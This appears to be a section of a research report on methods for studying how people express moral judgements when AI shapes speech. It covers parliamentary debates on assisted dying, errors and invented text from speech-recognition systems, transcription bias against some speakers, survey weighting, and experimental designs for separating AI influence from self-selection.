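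AI may also change the content of a speech. Decker found that AI-written speeches use "we" more and "I" less, and make fewer specific references. Claude, which Decker used to rate the texts, also scored them as more socially progressive than other speeches from the same party, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker suspects that this difference reflects chatbots' style and the kinds of document people use them for. Bills showed a smaller difference, which came from symbolic resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Someone studying only the speeches could mistake a chatbot's style for a change in politicians' values.

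### Speeches and interventions on assisted dying

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill proposed letting terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives. Party managers tell members how to vote on most bills, but they let members vote by conscience on this one. The House of Commons backed the bill by 330 votes to 275 in November 2024 and by 314 to 291 in June 2025.

In a free vote, parties don't give members a script, which could increase or decrease their use of AI. A member may work out what she thinks herself, or she may ask a chatbot. Campaigners on both sides also supply arguments.

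In the November debate, Danny Kruger, then a Conservative, argued in a long speech that the bill would endanger vulnerable people. When he referred to suicide, the Labour MP Cat Eccles interrupted to say that the word was offensive and asked him to correct it. Kruger said he was sorry if he had caused offence, but he kept the word because the bill would amend the Suicide Act.

Kruger's speech gives a fuller argument than the exchange does, but the printed record would look much the same whether he wrote it himself or worked from a draft by an aide or a chatbot. In the exchange, Eccles had to react to what he was saying, and he had to answer her at once. Her objection contains the moral judgement that calling a dying person's choice suicide wrongs that person, which a prepared speech might never have included.

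Both may have had the point ready, since campaigners had argued over the word for years. Interventions largely keep out drafted wording, but they keep out prepared ideas less well and do not prevent absorption at all. Live prompting is also possible, because members may use phones and tablets in the chamber. A member with ten minutes to wait could ask a chatbot for an awkward question, but using one would be harder for a member who has to answer within seconds.

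Detectors can't yet confirm any of this, because most interventions are shorter than Gillham's 100-word minimum. Researchers could pool hundreds of interventions from the 2024 and 2025 debates and compare them with interventions from September 2015, when the Commons debated and rejected an earlier assisted dying bill. Doing the same for the main speeches would show whether the signs of AI had increased in both or only in the speeches. If the official record's editors have changed how they edit since 2015, that would complicate the comparison.

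Another advantage of free votes over interviews and assemblies is that each member's reasons accompany a decision with real consequences. The majority fell from 55 to 23 between the two votes, partly because some members changed sides. Those who explained their switch in the chamber left a dated record of their moral views before and after it.

### Whom legislators speak for

Legislators are an unusual group. About 90% of the UK MPs elected in 2024 had been to university, according to the Sutton Trust, an education charity. By comparison, about a third of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales had a degree or similar qualification at the 2021 census. The charity also found that 23% of the MPs had attended private schools, compared with about 7% of the population. In 2022, the think tank IPPR classed 7% of MPs as working class based on their previous jobs, compared with 34% of working-age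 adults. In the US, the median age at the start of 2025 was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to Pew Research Center.

MPs' moral views also differ from the public's. In a YouGov poll shortly before the November 2024 vote, 73% of Britons said assisted dying should be legal in principle, while 55% of the MPs who voted backed the bill. Some of the gap must come from the difference between supporting a principle and supporting a particular bill, since several opponents said they objected to the bill's safeguards.

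MPs' votes can divide along party lines even when the parties give no instructions. About 61% of the Labour MPs who voted supported the bill, compared with 20% of the Conservatives. This may mean only that people with similar values join the same party. On ordinary bills, however, members may argue for things they don't believe. On the Hansard Society's podcast, the society's director, Ruth Fox, described government MPs who wanted to ban social media for under-16s but had to vote against a ban because ministers were not ready for one. A speech defending that vote would be poor evidence of what the speaker thinks is right.

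Legislators have a claim to speak for the public because voters chose them and can remove them. Reader says he receives more than 500 emails a week, and members often retell constituents' experiences in debates. Edmund Burke also argued to the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and should not simply repeat their opinions. On that view, MPs may be doing their job when their views on assisted dying differ from the public's.

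Burke's argument justifies giving members the power to decide, but their speeches aren't a sample of public opinion, because members aren't chosen at random. Even a constituent's story reaches the chamber second-hand, and AI may now process it first. Parliament has tested Copilot for tasks that include summarising members' correspondence. If Maureen, the retired nurse, writes three pages to her MP about her husband's illness, software may reduce them to a line about support for assisted dying, and the MP may then speak on her behalf without having read what she wrote.

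## How recordings become text

A setting that keeps AI out while people speak can let it in afterwards, because most researchers work from text rather than sound.

Suppose a university records Maureen, the retired nurse, at the public meeting on assisted dying. The microphone picks up coughs and scraping chairs along with her voice. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into words, and other software works out which voice said what. A person or a program then cleans the text, for example by removing "um" and repeated words. The university may translate or summarise the result before publishing it. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can carry through to the published text.

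Attributing lines to the wrong speaker can distort a transcript even when every word is right. Suppose one brother says, "You left her on her own," and the other replies, "I left her with you." If the software gives both lines to the same man, the transcript no longer shows who blamed whom. Each student in the MIT assembly wore a microphone, which makes such mistakes less likely than recording everyone with one phone in the middle of a table.

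### Counting the errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Transcription errors can be substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) or insertions (words nobody said). An hour of talk at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so an error rate of 5% means 450 errors. Yakura and colleagues report an average rate of about 5% for their transcription model on common English test recordings. Spontaneous speech is often harder to transcribe. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports a rate of 8.6% for Whisper's large-v3 model on older people's unscripted talk, which would mean about 770 errors in an hour at the same pace. Around half of the model's errors were deletions, and hesitations were especially likely to be left out.

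Word error rate counts every error equally, however much it changes the meaning. Suppose Maureen says, "It's not, it's not wrong to help her." One transcription program drops the repetition and writes, "It's not wrong to help her." That is two deletions in eight words, an error rate of 25%. Another program drops only the second "not" and writes, "It's not, it's wrong to help her." This reverses Maureen's judgement, but the error rate is only 12.5%.

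The score also depends on what the testers count as an error. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services on interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The transcripts date from October 2023. Most of the services removed "um" by default, but Amazon's kept it. Whisper scored better than Amazon's service when the researchers left hesitations and repetitions in the text, and worse when they removed them.

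When researchers asked six people with aphasia which style of transcript they preferred, all six chose the most heavily cleaned version because it came closest to what they had meant to say. A linguist studying how people hesitate over a moral question needs a transcript that keeps the hesitations. Both needs are legitimate, but if a team keeps only a clean transcript, later users can't study the hesitations.

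### Sentences nobody said

Some transcription errors are whole sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports running 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented passages. The researchers found these by transcribing everything twice and looking for text that changed between runs, so they would have missed any invention that was the same both times. About 38% of the transcripts with inventions included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship.

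In one recording, a speaker described a family waving and yelling from a truck. Whisper added "That was pretty, extremely barbaric" to the transcript. A researcher searching the transcripts for moral condemnation would find that sentence and attribute it to a speaker who had not condemned anyone. Several other transcripts included added thanks to viewers for watching, which would inflate a count of gratitude.

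Whisper improved during 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings for which it had invented text, it did so again for only 12 in December. They found no invented text in transcripts of the same recordings from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the 187 because Whisper failed on them, and another system might fail on different ones. Mei and colleagues' wider comparison, which is better evidence, also found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts.

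Some newer speech recognition systems produce text even when nobody has spoken. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about 25% of them, and FunASR for 29%. In *MECAT* (2025), a small model reported that a silent clip contained the words "Oh no, I'm sorry." Google's Gemini 2.5 models correctly reported no speech in either of the two silent clips shown.

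Whisper itself remains in wide use. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 42 clips of an empty room, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. Part of the model predicts likely text, as a chatbot does, guided by the audio. When the audio contains little or no speech, the model may still produce fluent sentences.

Training can reduce the problem, but sometimes it also makes the model miss real speech. A version of Whisper tuned partly on recordings without speech wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips. But it recovered only 41% of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. An answer like "No, no, no" might be missing from its transcript. Zolkepli's best version did better on both counts, but it still wrote words for nearly half of a set of real recordings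 without voices.

Long silences are common in the recordings most relevant to this report. In the grandparents' project, about 80,000 of the files from people's daily lives contained no audible sound. If large-v3 produced invented text for these files at the same rate as for Zolkepli's recordings of empty rooms, it would do so for roughly 50,000 of them, about 20 times the number of genuine moral snippets in the archive coded in 2023. Voice-detection software could remove most of the silent files before transcription, but pauses within speech would remain, such as when someone hesitates while deciding whether she has forgiven her brother. Koenecke and colleagues found that invented text was more common in recordings with longer pauses.

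### Whose words come through

In 2020, Stanford researchers published a test of five companies' speech recognition systems on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* adds that the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples, compared with fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came from how people sounded as well as from any differences in grammar.

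Error rates have fallen a lot since then, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The larger version of Qwen3-ASR had the lowest rate for Black speakers, 8.5%, compared with only 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper's large-v3 had the smallest gap, with 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing Whisper for fairness would therefore mean more errors for both groups. Because the speakers were reading, the test leaves out differences in grammar and word choice, which could widen the gap in conversation.

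Unequal transcription error rates can change whose moral views reach a dataset. Suppose a team records equal numbers of ten-word judgements from Black and white speakers, transcribes them with Qwen3-ASR and discards any that contain a mistake. If errors were independent from word to word, about 41% of the Black speakers' judgements would remain (0.915 to the tenth power), compared with 75% of the white speakers'. Black speakers' share of the collection would fall from half to about 35%. Few teams are that strict, but discarding only garbled statements has a milder version of the same effect. Keeping them is no better if the errors change what people seem to believe.

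Error rates also vary with accent. Whisper's large-v3 made more errors on Indian-accented English than a much smaller Whisper model did, 19.0% against 17.6%, mainly because it inserted so many extra words. It turned a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens." *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews work that found higher error rates for Yakama, Chicano and African American English. Error rates are even higher for some languages. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports word error rates above 100% for every version of Whisper it tested on Bambara, a major language of Mali. A rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Adapting one version to Bambara cut its rate from 107% to 59%.

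Human transcribers don't necessarily solve this. For *Testifying while Black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues asked 27 Philadelphia court reporters to transcribe recorded sentences of African American English. The reporters were certified as at least 95% accurate, but they made a mistake in about two of every five sentences. "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood," which removes the denial and places the speaker there. The reporters heard the sentences without the context a trial provides, so they may do better in court. But even without AI, a defendant's excuse could enter the official record as something close to a confession.

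How often transcription software fails also depends on the setting. Zolkepli searched several speech collections for clear failures, meaning long runs of a repeated word or text produced where a voice detector found no speech. These appeared in 0.05% of clips from the European Parliament and 2.94% of clips from spontaneous meetings recorded with distant microphones. The software is thus least reliable on the informal talk that is least likely to have been drafted with AI, and most reliable on formal speeches, which people often prepare.

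### Translation and summary

Translation adds a layer of interpretation. The German phrase "Das gehört sich nicht" means roughly "one doesn't do that." A translator, human or machine, could write "That's not done," which sounds like a remark about manners, or "That's wrong," which sounds like a moral verdict. A researcher comparing countries would then be comparing translators' choices as well as people's values.

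Summaries are riskier because they discard most of the text, and errors in the transcript make them worse. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) found word error rates of around 30% on difficult speech. Drawing on earlier research, it concluded that software can identify the topic of a transcript despite many errors, but that summarising is more fragile, with some models getting worse even at very low error rates. Software might therefore correctly report that people at a table discussed euthanasia but misreport what they thought of it.

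*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies the mistakes found in summaries of conversations, such as skipping a turn, distorting a point of view, crediting a remark to the wrong speaker or changing the meaning of what someone said. It also tested whether three language models could find these mistakes. GPT-5 was good at spotting skipped turns and distorted viewpoints, but all three models struggled to spot changed meaning. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, using one AI to check another's summary gives little protection against a summary that reverses a speaker's judgement.

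### What human editors change

Human editors also revise official records. In Hansard, the report of debates in the UK Parliament, they leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, but are supposed to keep everything that adds to the meaning or the argument. In *The Hansard Hazard* (2007), Sandra Mollin compared a sample of the record with recordings. She found that the editors had removed hesitations and unfinished sentences, and had also replaced some of the speakers' words and grammar with more formal alternatives. Hansard is therefore a poor source for how bluntly an MP spoke, though a decent one for her argument.

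Members of the US House of Representatives may revise their own remarks before publication, but since 1995 the rules have allowed only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections.

In a larger comparison, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of European Parliament recordings paired with transcripts. The transcripts differed from the audio in about 40% of the clips and 3% of the words. They regularly left out the speaker's opening "thank you, Mr President," and the researchers found the same omission in sessions from June 2026. This doesn't affect the speaker's argument, but a study of how politicians express thanks would miss many examples if it relied on these transcripts.

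Developers use VoxPopuli to test speech recognition, and some systems have learned to reproduce mistakes in its transcripts. The six models with the best scores reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes, while the rest reproduced 10% or fewer. Researchers at the voice AI company Hume AI showed that several models could recognize the words missing from the transcripts, because they usually included those words when a short clip of ordinary conversation followed the speech. The models mostly stopped reproducing the mistakes when the voices were unfamiliar, so the problem may have little effect on other recordings, but it makes published error rates lower than they should be.

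Some institutions now use speech recognition to draft their transcripts. Japan's House of Representatives has done so since 2011 and Estonia's parliament since 2020, with people correcting the drafts. India's Supreme Court began using AI to transcribe some hearings in 2023. Editors of machine drafts have to catch errors in fluent sentences, which are harder to notice than gibberish.

### When the software changes

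Changing transcription software partway through a series of recordings can make it look as if people have started to talk differently. In YouTube's automatic transcripts, Yakura and colleagues found that "um" became unusually common from about May 2020. They thought this was probably because YouTube had switched to a model that wrote "um" down where the old one left it out, rather than because speakers had changed.

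The arithmetic is simple:

recorded use = actual use × share the software keeps

Suppose people consistently say "um" twice in every 100 words. If the old software keeps a tenth of them and the new software keeps nine-tenths, recorded use rises ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.8 per 100 words, even though nobody's speech has changed. Software that cleans transcripts more heavily could likewise make "I suppose" or "I don't know" appear less common. A team that switched to such software in 2024 might conclude that people had become surer of their moral views.

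Yakura and colleagues avoided this by transcribing every podcast episode themselves with the same model and settings. They argue that any remaining errors stay constant over time, so they can't produce a sudden change when ChatGPT appeared. That is right as long as the recordings stay similar. If podcasters bought better microphones or invited guests with different accents, the same model would make different errors in different years. Such changes are usually gradual, though, so they threaten a study of slow trends more than one that looks for a break at a particular date.

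### Transcription as administration

Many people treat transcription as clerical. The Civil Justice Council's February consultation paper grouped it with spelling correction and formatting as an "administrative use" of AI that doesn't generate substantive content, and proposed that lawyers shouldn't have to declare using AI for it.

There is a reasonable case for this in court, where a witness reads and signs her statement, a lawyer is responsible for it, and the other side can question her about it. If the software adds a sentence, someone has a chance to object. But this protection depends on people reading carefully, and the claimant with the smart glasses had signed statements in a language he said he couldn't read. Software that adds a condemnation or drops a "not" has also generated substance, whatever its users intended. People recorded for research have even less protection, since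 most never see their transcripts.

The most useful precaution is to keep the audio, because words missing from a transcript can't be recovered without it. When privacy rules require researchers to delete recordings, they need to check the transcripts against them first. They should also use one transcription model for the whole collection and note its exact version and settings, or re-transcribe everything if they change it.

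Checking a large enough sample by hand shows how common errors are. If a share p of clips contains invented text, the chance that n randomly chosen clips include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1% of clips contain invented text, the chance of finding none is 37% in a sample of 100 clips and 5% in a sample of 300. The team should check each main group of speakers separately, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. It should also listen to every passage it plans to quote.

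Running several different speech recognition systems on a recording can show which parts a person should check by listening. Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where four models all disagreed with the VoxPopuli transcript in the same way, and human checkers had also corrected 93% of those places. Models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a transcript is right than disagreement is that something is wrong.

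Finally, the team should store the raw output next to any cleaned, translated or summarised version. A reader can then see where Maureen hesitated and decide whether it matters.

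## Who is heard, and what weighting can correct

Even a perfect transcript records only the people who spoke. Suppose 200 people attend the meeting on assisted dying, Maureen and 11 others take the microphone, and eight of the 12 oppose changing the law. The university can report what those 12 people said, but whether it can learn anything about the town from the recording depends on how they came to speak and what the university wants to know.

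A claim that speakers are representative should specify both the population and what is being measured, such as the share of people who oppose a law or the range of reasons people give. Many sources, like focus groups, are better for finding the range of reasons than for estimating the share of people who hold a view. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), an interview study of moral judgements about AI, researchers chose people who differed in profession, political ideology and education. That made them more likely to hear different kinds of argument, but the number of interviewees who made each argument would not be a reliable measure of how common it is among the public.

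Hearing the range of arguments also takes fewer people than measuring how common each view is. If 5% of a population would make a certain argument, a random sample of 59 speakers has a 95% chance of including at least one person who makes it (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). Estimating to within 3 percentage points how many people hold a common view takes a sample of more than 1,000.

### How weighting works

When a sample has too few people from some group, analysts usually count each of them more heavily:

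weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose 10 of 100 speakers left school at 16, compared with 30% of the population. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 3 (30 ÷ 10), and each of the other 90 gets about 0.78 (70 ÷ 90). If 8 of the 10 early leavers and 36 of the other 90 support assisted dying, support is 44% before weighting and 52% after.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the answer now depends heavily on ten people. A standard approximation for the loss is the effective sample size:

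effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is 100² ÷ (10 × 3² + 90 × 0.78²), or about 69. The 100 speakers give roughly the precision of 69 unweighted ones, and the margin of error grows from 9.8 points to 11.8. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), includes survey responses from 127 people who had heard nothing about AI. After weighting, they counted as 97, with a margin of error of 10 points.

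Weighting can correct a group's share of the results, but it can't add arguments that no speaker made. If 5% of early leavers would raise a particular objection, the chance that at least one speaker raises it is about 40% with ten early leavers and 79% with 30. Giving each of the ten a weight of 3 makes them count as 30 in a percentage, but the chance of hearing the objection stays at about 40%.

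### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for a group with no speakers, because the formula would divide by a sample share of zero. Analysts usually merge the missing group with a similar one. If nobody aged 75 or over spoke, for example, they might let people aged 65 to 74 represent that group. This could be harmless in a study of parking rules, but it is a poor solution in a study of assisted dying. Having one speaker is hardly better, since the Finnish energy assembly's only participant aged 75 or over would have needed a weight of about 7.

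Weighting, like quotas, assumes that the people who take part resemble the people in the same group who refuse. A retired nurse who agrees to a recorded interview is given extra weight to represent retired nurses who refused, even if their views are very different.

Researchers can rarely check this assumption because they seldom know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since governments counted the doses. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with the official figures. For people aged 18 to 59, the surveys were wrong by an average of 11 points before weighting for traits such as age and education, and by 9 points after it. Weighting helped in 18 of 23 surveys but removed less than a fifth of the average error. For people aged 60 and over, it cut the error from 7 points to 6.

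Most of the later surveys overstated vaccination. Vaccinated people may have been more willing to take part, but some unvaccinated people probably lied, and the official count may have missed some doses, so the 9-point gap can't all be attributed to who answered.

A larger sample doesn't help if the people who respond don't represent the population. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with the official count. One typically had 25,000 respondents and overstated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points even after weighting, while the other had about 2,700 and overstated it by 14. A million podcast episodes could likewise produce a wrong estimate with a very small margin of error.

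Willingness to talk can be related to morality. Pew Research Center (2017) found that its weighted telephone polls differed from benchmark surveys by only 2.7 points on average but greatly overstated civic engagement, probably because people who take part in their communities also take part in polls. A study of duty to neighbours that used such a sample would overrepresent dutiful people. Moral views also lack an official benchmark, since no register records, for example, how many people think that abandoning a sick wife is wrong. A referendum on a moral question, like New Zealand's 2020 vote on assisted dying, comes closest, but it covers one question and only the people who vote.

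### The people who avoid AI

A researcher who wants speech without absorption might record only people who don't use chatbots, but they are a distinctive group. The table shows Gottfried and colleagues' US figures alongside those from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026).

| | US adults who ever use a chatbot, February 2026 | EU residents aged 16–74 who used generative AI in the previous three months, 2025 |
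|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49% | 33% |
| Youngest group | 66% (18–29) | 64% (16–24) |
| Oldest group | 23% (65 and over) | 7% (65–74) |
| Most advantaged | 66% (upper income) | 49% (high education) |
| Least advantaged | 41% (lower income) | 22% (low education) |

The surveys asked different questions about different years, so the gap between 49% and 33% doesn't measure how far Europe is behind. Within the EU, use ranged from 48% in Denmark to 18% in Romania. Highly educated people used AI most in every EU country analysed except Ireland, according to Euronews (2026).

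A sample of non-users will therefore be older, poorer and less educated than the population. If people aged 65 and over are about 23% of American adults, they are about 35% of those who don't use chatbots. Weighting can correct this with little loss of precision. Based on rough population shares for the four age groups in the US survey, 1,000 non-users weighted to match the ages of all adults would give about the same precision as an unweighted sample of 910.

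Weighting can't correct for people's reasons for avoiding AI. In the US survey, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many also worried about privacy or accuracy. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, found that 40.5% of non-users either didn't know about chatbots or couldn't use them, while the rest had decided against them. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that some scientists who program avoid AI for ethical reasons, most often its environmental impact and the conduct of AI companies. A 25-year-old who has never used a chatbot is thus more likely than most people her age to have a moral objection to it, and giving extra weight to people like her makes such objections count for more.

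As more people use AI, it has become harder for a sample to be both insulated from AI and representative. According to Pew Research Center's yearly figures, excluding ChatGPT users would have removed 18% of American adults in 2023 and 44% in 2026, though the survey question changed slightly. Among people aged 30 to 49, the share rose from 21% to 55%.

Where a researcher recruits also matters. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited 960 participants through Prolific, of whom only 63 did not use generative AI. Weighting non-users up to 51%, roughly their share of American adults, would give each a weight of nearly 8 and reduce the effective sample size to about 227. Those 63 people also do paid tasks online, so they are unlikely to resemble an 80-year-old who has never heard of ChatGPT.

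Removing AI-written statements instead of AI users doesn't avoid the conflict, as with the survey answers that Zhang, Xu and Alvero studied. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) points to a similar problem with messages to other people. Younger, better educated and richer people were more likely to use chatbots to write such messages, although income wasn't clearly related to general chatbot use.

### Influence or selection

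Suppose 40% of people use chatbots, and 60% of them accept some moral claim, such as that it is wrong to eat meat. The other 60% of people don't use chatbots, and 45% of them accept it. Then:

acceptance in the population = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%

The figure for non-users alone is 45%. A researcher who wants to know what people would think without AI has to choose between these numbers, and the choice depends on what caused the 15-point gap.

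If chatbots had no effect and their users, who tend to be younger, were already more likely to accept the claim, then 51% is the right answer, and dropping the users would produce an error of 6 points. If users and non-users started out alike and chatbots persuaded some of the users, then 45% is closer to what people would have said without chatbots. If each explanation accounts for half the gap, the answer is 48%.

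The uninfluenced figure could also lie outside that range. If 70% of users would have accepted the claim without AI, and chatbots talked some of them out of it, the figure would be 55%. A single survey would give the same result in all these cases.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were more supportive of building AI systems that have experiences of their own, and less inclined to ban them. Using AI may have made people warmer towards the idea, or people who liked the idea may have used AI more. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) warns of the same ambiguity in its own comparison of AI use and attitudes. Adjusting for age and education removes the part of the attitude gap between heavier and lighter users that those traits explain, but not the part due to curiosity, trust or anything else the survey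 didn't measure.

### Interviewing the same people again

Separating influence from selection requires knowing what users thought before they used AI. Suppose a team had interviewed everyone in the invented example in 2022. If 57% of the future users and 42% of the others accepted the claim then, both groups have since risen by 3 points, and selection explains the gap. If both groups stood at 42%, chatbots are a plausible cause, but not the only one. Starting university, for example, might lead someone both to take up ChatGPT and to change her mind about meat.

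Moral judgements seem steady enough for this method to work. In Teng and colleagues' study, when participants only made small talk with a chatbot about a case, their average rating of how wrong it was went from 5.40 to 5.37 over two weeks.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people through 28 days of daily conversation with an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the share who would rather discuss a personal matter with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to other subjects, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. The groups started at different levels, which complicates the comparison, and preferring an AI as a confidant isn't a moral view. But people who discuss their problems with a chatbot may discuss them less with friends, in which case recordings made at home would capture less of their moral reasoning.

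Few teams have records of moral judgements spoken before ChatGPT by people they can still contact. Teams that recorded daily conversation before 2022 could ask the same participants to carry a recorder again, if the original consent allows it.

### Taking AI away

Random assignment deals with selection directly, because chance decides who uses AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July, they randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. They could detect the use of other chatbots on phones only if participants reported it.

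The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. AI may therefore affect how much people talk to one another as well as which words they use.

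Zhao and colleagues didn't ask about right and wrong, but another team could add spoken answers to moral dilemmas at the start and end of such a trial. That team would face problems with dropout, compliance and recruitment. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, only 80% of participants finished, and the one-day group lost more people than the two-week group. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% had kept to the rules. The researchers also had to screen 7,900 people and could use only those who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the heaviest users may have stayed away.

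Two weeks is also a short time for a habit of thought to fade. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the shift in people's moral leanings remained two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot. If a trial found no change after 14 days without AI, the reason could be that AI has no influence or that its influence lasts.

A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in Velez and colleagues' study. Measuring views beforehand would reduce that number.

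Researchers can also give AI to people who lack it. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a trial registration, describes a plan to offer university students in Benin a WhatsApp chatbot around the April 2026 presidential election and measure their political knowledge and attitudes. Such trials work best where few people already use AI, and those places are becoming rarer.

### Places that got AI at different times

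When a tool reaches one place before another, researchers can compare the changes in each:

effect = change in the place with access − change in the place without it

This method assumes that both places would otherwise have followed the same trend. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Change.org, where people write petitions saying what ought to be done. In late 2023, the site's AI writing tool was fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada for 11 weeks before it reached Australia. Trends in the four countries had been similar beforehand.

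Access to the tool lengthened the typical petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions 23% more similar to one another on a measure of meaning. Plain verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The petitions did not attract more signatures or comments. These results come from drafting on a screen, so they show how AI changes written moral demands but not whether petitioners changed their minds.

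Nobody seems to have done the same for speech. Italy would be an obvious case, since ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks from 31 March 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal over that period, and a linguist could compare podcasts in the same way. But few people had used ChatGPT for long by then, and a month is little time for speech to change. A ban is also weak evidence that people aren't using ChatGPT. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used it more in countries that prohibited it than in countries that allowed it.

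Languages that chatbots handle badly may offer a better opportunity. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests studying how AI use in a country changes when a new model becomes much better at that country's main language. If recordings from before and after existed, researchers could check whether speech changed at the same time.

### Languages with recordings and languages without

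Such recordings exist for only a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and most of the open ones are unsuitable for studying moral expression. Mozilla's Common Voice covers more than 100 languages, but mainly with volunteers reading sentences aloud. When a volunteer reads "He should have told her", the sentence doesn't express the volunteer's own moral judgment.

Parliaments supply the best multilingual material. ParlaMint, a free collection, has debate transcripts from 29 European countries and regions, mostly from 2015 to 2022. VoxPopuli, the European Parliament collection with the faulty transcripts, has transcribed audio in about 15 languages. Both consist of politicians' speech, and most of it predates ChatGPT. Many African and Asian parliaments publish their debates too, but often only in national or former colonial languages. Kenya's official record, for example, is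 in English and Swahili, so it contains almost nothing in Kikuyu or Luo, languages that many Kenyans argue in at home.

Open recordings of ordinary conversation are much scarcer. English has the best coverage. The Spoken British National Corpus 2014 has 11.5 million words of informal talk, though volunteers recorded it between 2012 and 2016. German and Japanese also have substantial collections of everyday conversation, with some restrictions on access. Most languages of Africa, South Asia, the Pacific and the Americas have little or no recorded conversation that the public can download and search for moral judgements. African Next Voices, released in 2025, is an exception in scale, with about 9,000 hours in 18 languages, but its speakers mostly discuss topics set by the project, such as farming and health.

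The languages with the fewest recordings may also be the ones chatbots have affected least. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* found that people used a major free chatbot disproportionately in English, particularly in countries whose main language the models handled poorly. Speech in those languages should therefore contain little of a chatbot's wording. Transcription software also handles this speech worst, as the error rates for Bambara show, so a team would need to pay people to transcribe it.

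People can carry a chatbot's views into another language more easily than its wording. A woman in Mali might ask a chatbot in French whether to lend money to a brother who has never repaid her, then argue about it with her mother in Bambara. Researchers could not detect the chatbot's influence with any list of marker words, because she would have translated its advice herself.
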